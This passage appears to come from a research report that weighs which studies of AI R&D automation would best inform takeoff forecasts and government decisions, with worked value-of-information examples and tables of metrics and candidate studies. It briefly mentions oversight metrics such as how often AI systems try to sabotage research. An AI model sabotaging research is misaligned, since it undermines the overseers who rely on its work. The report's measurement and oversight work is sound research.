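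But running studies in sequence takes longer. If each study in the example takes six months and the government must decide within nine, it has to run both at once and accept a net value of 5 instead of 7.5.

### Results that arrive in time

A study has no value for a decision made before its results are ready. If the deadline is uncertain, one simple approach is to multiply the study's value by the chance that it finishes in time. With preparation again costing 30, a test of B that would be worth 4 if it were sure to finish in time is worth only 2.4 if the chance is 60%, which is less than the 2.8 from a quick test of A.

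This calculation overstates a study's value if studies are most likely to be late when takeoff is fast. Suppose a study always finishes in time when automation is five years away, but never when it is one year away. It still has a 60% chance of being ready, but it is worth nothing, because the government receives the result only when waiting was the right choice anyway. A funder worried about fast takeoffs should therefore check whether a study would finish by the earliest plausible deadline, not the average one.

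Some quantities also change while researchers are measuring them. Suppose a study finds that coding uplift is exactly 2, and the excess over 1 doubles every 3.5 to 6.9 months, as earlier surveys suggested.

| Age of the measurement | Uplift now |
|---|---|
| New | 2 |
| 2.5 months | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| 5 months | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| 10 months | 3.7 to 8.2 |

After five months, uncertainty about growth alone exceeds the error of the new trial considered earlier, which would measure an uplift of 2 as between 1.8 and 2.3. For a quantity that changes this fast, several rough measurements can be more useful than one precise one.

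Repeated measurements also show how fast a quantity is growing, but only if they are far enough apart. If the true doubling time were five months, the two surveys a year apart described earlier would give an estimate between 4.5 and 5.8 months. Surveys only four months apart could give anything from 3.8 to 8.4 months, which is no better than the range we already have. Waiting a year is hard to justify if the Superhuman AI Researcher may arrive in 2027. Company records avoid the wait because they already cover past years.

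METR (2025) planned to assess each AI company regularly and combine the results into an assessment of the whole industry. METR's two 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reporting on automated research came out six months apart. Uplift can change a lot in that time, so lighter checks in between would be useful.

More data may not make a forecast more certain. Around the start of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project how much a year of new data should narrow its forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive. One forecaster replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average, but "could easily go up". Evidence that it will arrive later would spread the forecast over more years, partly because staff and computing power are expected to grow more slowly in later years.

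A small example shows how both parts of the reply can be true. Suppose there is a 70% chance that progress is fast, in which case the Automated Coder is expected in two years, with a standard deviation of one year. Otherwise it is expected in eight years, with a standard deviation of five. The overall standard deviation is then about four years. If a year of data shows which case is true, the standard deviation either falls to one year or rises to five. On average, the variance falls by almost half, even though there is a 30% chance that the forecast becomes less certain.

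The evidence from 2026 favoured earlier dates, and the forecasters became more confident. If it had favoured later dates, they would have had more left to learn and more time to learn it. A funder should therefore hold back part of the budget at the start, since the first results will change what is worth studying next.

### Metrics that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, and how this affects progress and human oversight. The table lists the eight most relevant to takeoff models. The feasibility ratings come from the paper. The paper does not match its metrics to the inputs of takeoff models, so the last column is this report's judgement.

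| Metric | Feasibility | Who could collect it | Model input it would inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | high | companies and outside evaluators | research taste, share of tasks AI can do |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | moderate | companies and outside evaluators | uplift, research taste |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | moderate to high | companies, or outsiders using published data | pace of software progress |
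| Staff surveys | high | companies, using questions that outsiders design | uplift and its growth |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | moderate | companies, using software that outsiders write | share of tasks AI does, share of research time spent coding |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | moderate to high | companies, or outsiders for the headcount | research labour, r, gap between top and median researchers |
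| How companies divide compute between uses | moderate to high | companies reporting confidentially to governments, or outsiders making rough estimates | experiment compute, σ |
| Compute's share of research spending | high | companies reporting confidentially to governments | output elasticity of compute |

The other six, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research, mainly concern oversight. Two of them, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the list of actions it may take without human approval, would also give a rough idea of how much research AI directs.

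Compute's share of spending can greatly affect how much extra labour would speed up research. If σ is 0.83, unlimited labour would make research about 14 times as fast at the low end of Ho and Whitfill's guessed range for this share, but only about four times as fast at the high end. Companies already record what they spend on computing and staff, so their ordinary accounts could help measure the share. Chan and colleagues caution that a rising share could reflect larger training runs or changes in chip prices instead of automation, so analysts would also need to know how companies use their compute.

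Many of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so a warning might come too late. They could also miss the most important change because, as Chan and colleagues point out, automating the one human task that holds back otherwise automated research could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. In Kwa's equation, raising the automated share from 98% to 99% doubles effective labour, just as raising it from zero to 50% does. A metric with an error of one percentage point would be precise enough for the first half of automation but almost useless near the end. At that stage, companies should be as precise as they can in measuring the small share of work that people still do.

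Companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention, or they might define research tasks differently from one another. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the figures or collect the data themselves using standard methods.

### What more effort can't buy

Skilled evaluators and access to companies are probably scarcer than funding for these studies. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to track how AI speeds up its own development. If a person-year costs $500,000 including overheads, the half person-year that METR spent on its assessment at Anthropic cost about $250,000.

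According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and outsiders need this information to estimate σ or the pace of software progress. Staff surveys are much less sensitive but also less reliable. A funder who pays only for evidence that companies are willing to publish may therefore get the weakest evidence.

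To protect company secrets, governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals or averages. But an average could hide the company that matters most. If three companies have accelerations of 1.1, 1.2 and 2.5, the average is 1.6. A government worried about a takeoff beginning at one company also needs to know the highest figure.

Redaction can make a study worthless to one audience without reducing its value to another. Suppose an evaluator's verdict on A is right 80% of the time, but a government that can't see the evidence trusts it as if it were right only 65% of the time. When preparing costs 30, the government would need to trust the verdict at 69% to change its decision, so it ignores the verdict and loses the whole gain of 2.8. The company has seen the evidence and can still act on the verdict.

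In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. Companies would benefit too, because they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents. Cotra accepts that limited staff and the need to protect intellectual property rule out full transparency. For instance, METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts.

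If evaluators show a regulator the details that competitors could copy, instead of publishing them, outside scientists have to trust the regulator's judgement.

Some studies need no special access. Epoch AI tested for acceleration using capability measures available to outsiders, and METR has looked for it in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A single published number can also make outside research possible. Kwa estimated researcher uplift from the growth in Anthropic's code output, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this growth almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If companies published such a figure every quarter under the same definition, outsiders could track its growth with almost no extra effort.

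### Candidate studies

The table compares ten studies that could inform takeoff models. An asterisk marks a figure based on judgement. The other figures come from completed studies or earlier calculations, many of which rest on illustrative assumptions. The delay runs from the start of the study to a usable result.

| Study | Quantity it informs | Decision it could change | Likely precision | Delay | Cost | Who can do it |
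|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment inside a company | acceleration, and how much of it is due to AI | company: whether it has crossed its safety threshold | 1.5 to 2.8 for an estimate of 1.9, with AI's share much less certain | 11 weeks | half a person-year | evaluator with deep access |
| Light check of each new model | change in the pace of progress | evaluator: whether to begin a full assessment | rough* | 2 to 4 weeks* | a few person-weeks* | evaluator with the company's benchmark scores |
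| Trial that randomly assigns developers to work with or without AI | coding uplift today | funder: quick or slow projects | 1.8 to 2.3 if the truth is 2 | 6 months | several hundred thousand dollars* | evaluator or company |
| Two identical staff surveys a year apart | growth of uplift | funder: quick or slow projects | doubling time of 4.5 to 5.8 months if the truth is 5 | 12 months | tens of thousands of dollars* | company or outside researchers |
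| Yearly records of how companies used their compute | σ and the output elasticity of compute | government: whether to cap computing power | could show which of the two rival estimates of σ is closer* | 1 to 3 months* | little staff time, but very sensitive data* | companies, reporting to a government |
| Random compute budgets for researchers | σ | government: whether to cap computing power | about 50 researchers could distinguish 0.5 from 2.58 | 6 to 12 months* | millions of dollars* | company or well-funded laboratory |
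| Comparison of leading models of different sizes trained with the same software | pace of software progress | government: how soon to act | yearly gain of between twofold and tenfold | 1 to 3 months if the models exist* | small if the models exist* | companies |
| Human experts attempting TasteVal tasks with hidden scores | whether people cope better than AI with vague goals | government: how much time to allow after automation | weak, with only four tasks* | 2 to 3 months* | about $110,000 | independent researchers |
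| Publication of Anthropic's automation ratings for 378 kinds of research | share of research that still needs people | government: how soon to act | detailed, but from one company's own ratings* | weeks* | almost nothing* | Anthropic |
| Follow-up of projects that AI and researchers each recommend | how well AI chooses problems | government: how much time to allow after automation | poor at first, better as projects finish* | at least 6 months* | the cost of the projects* | companies |
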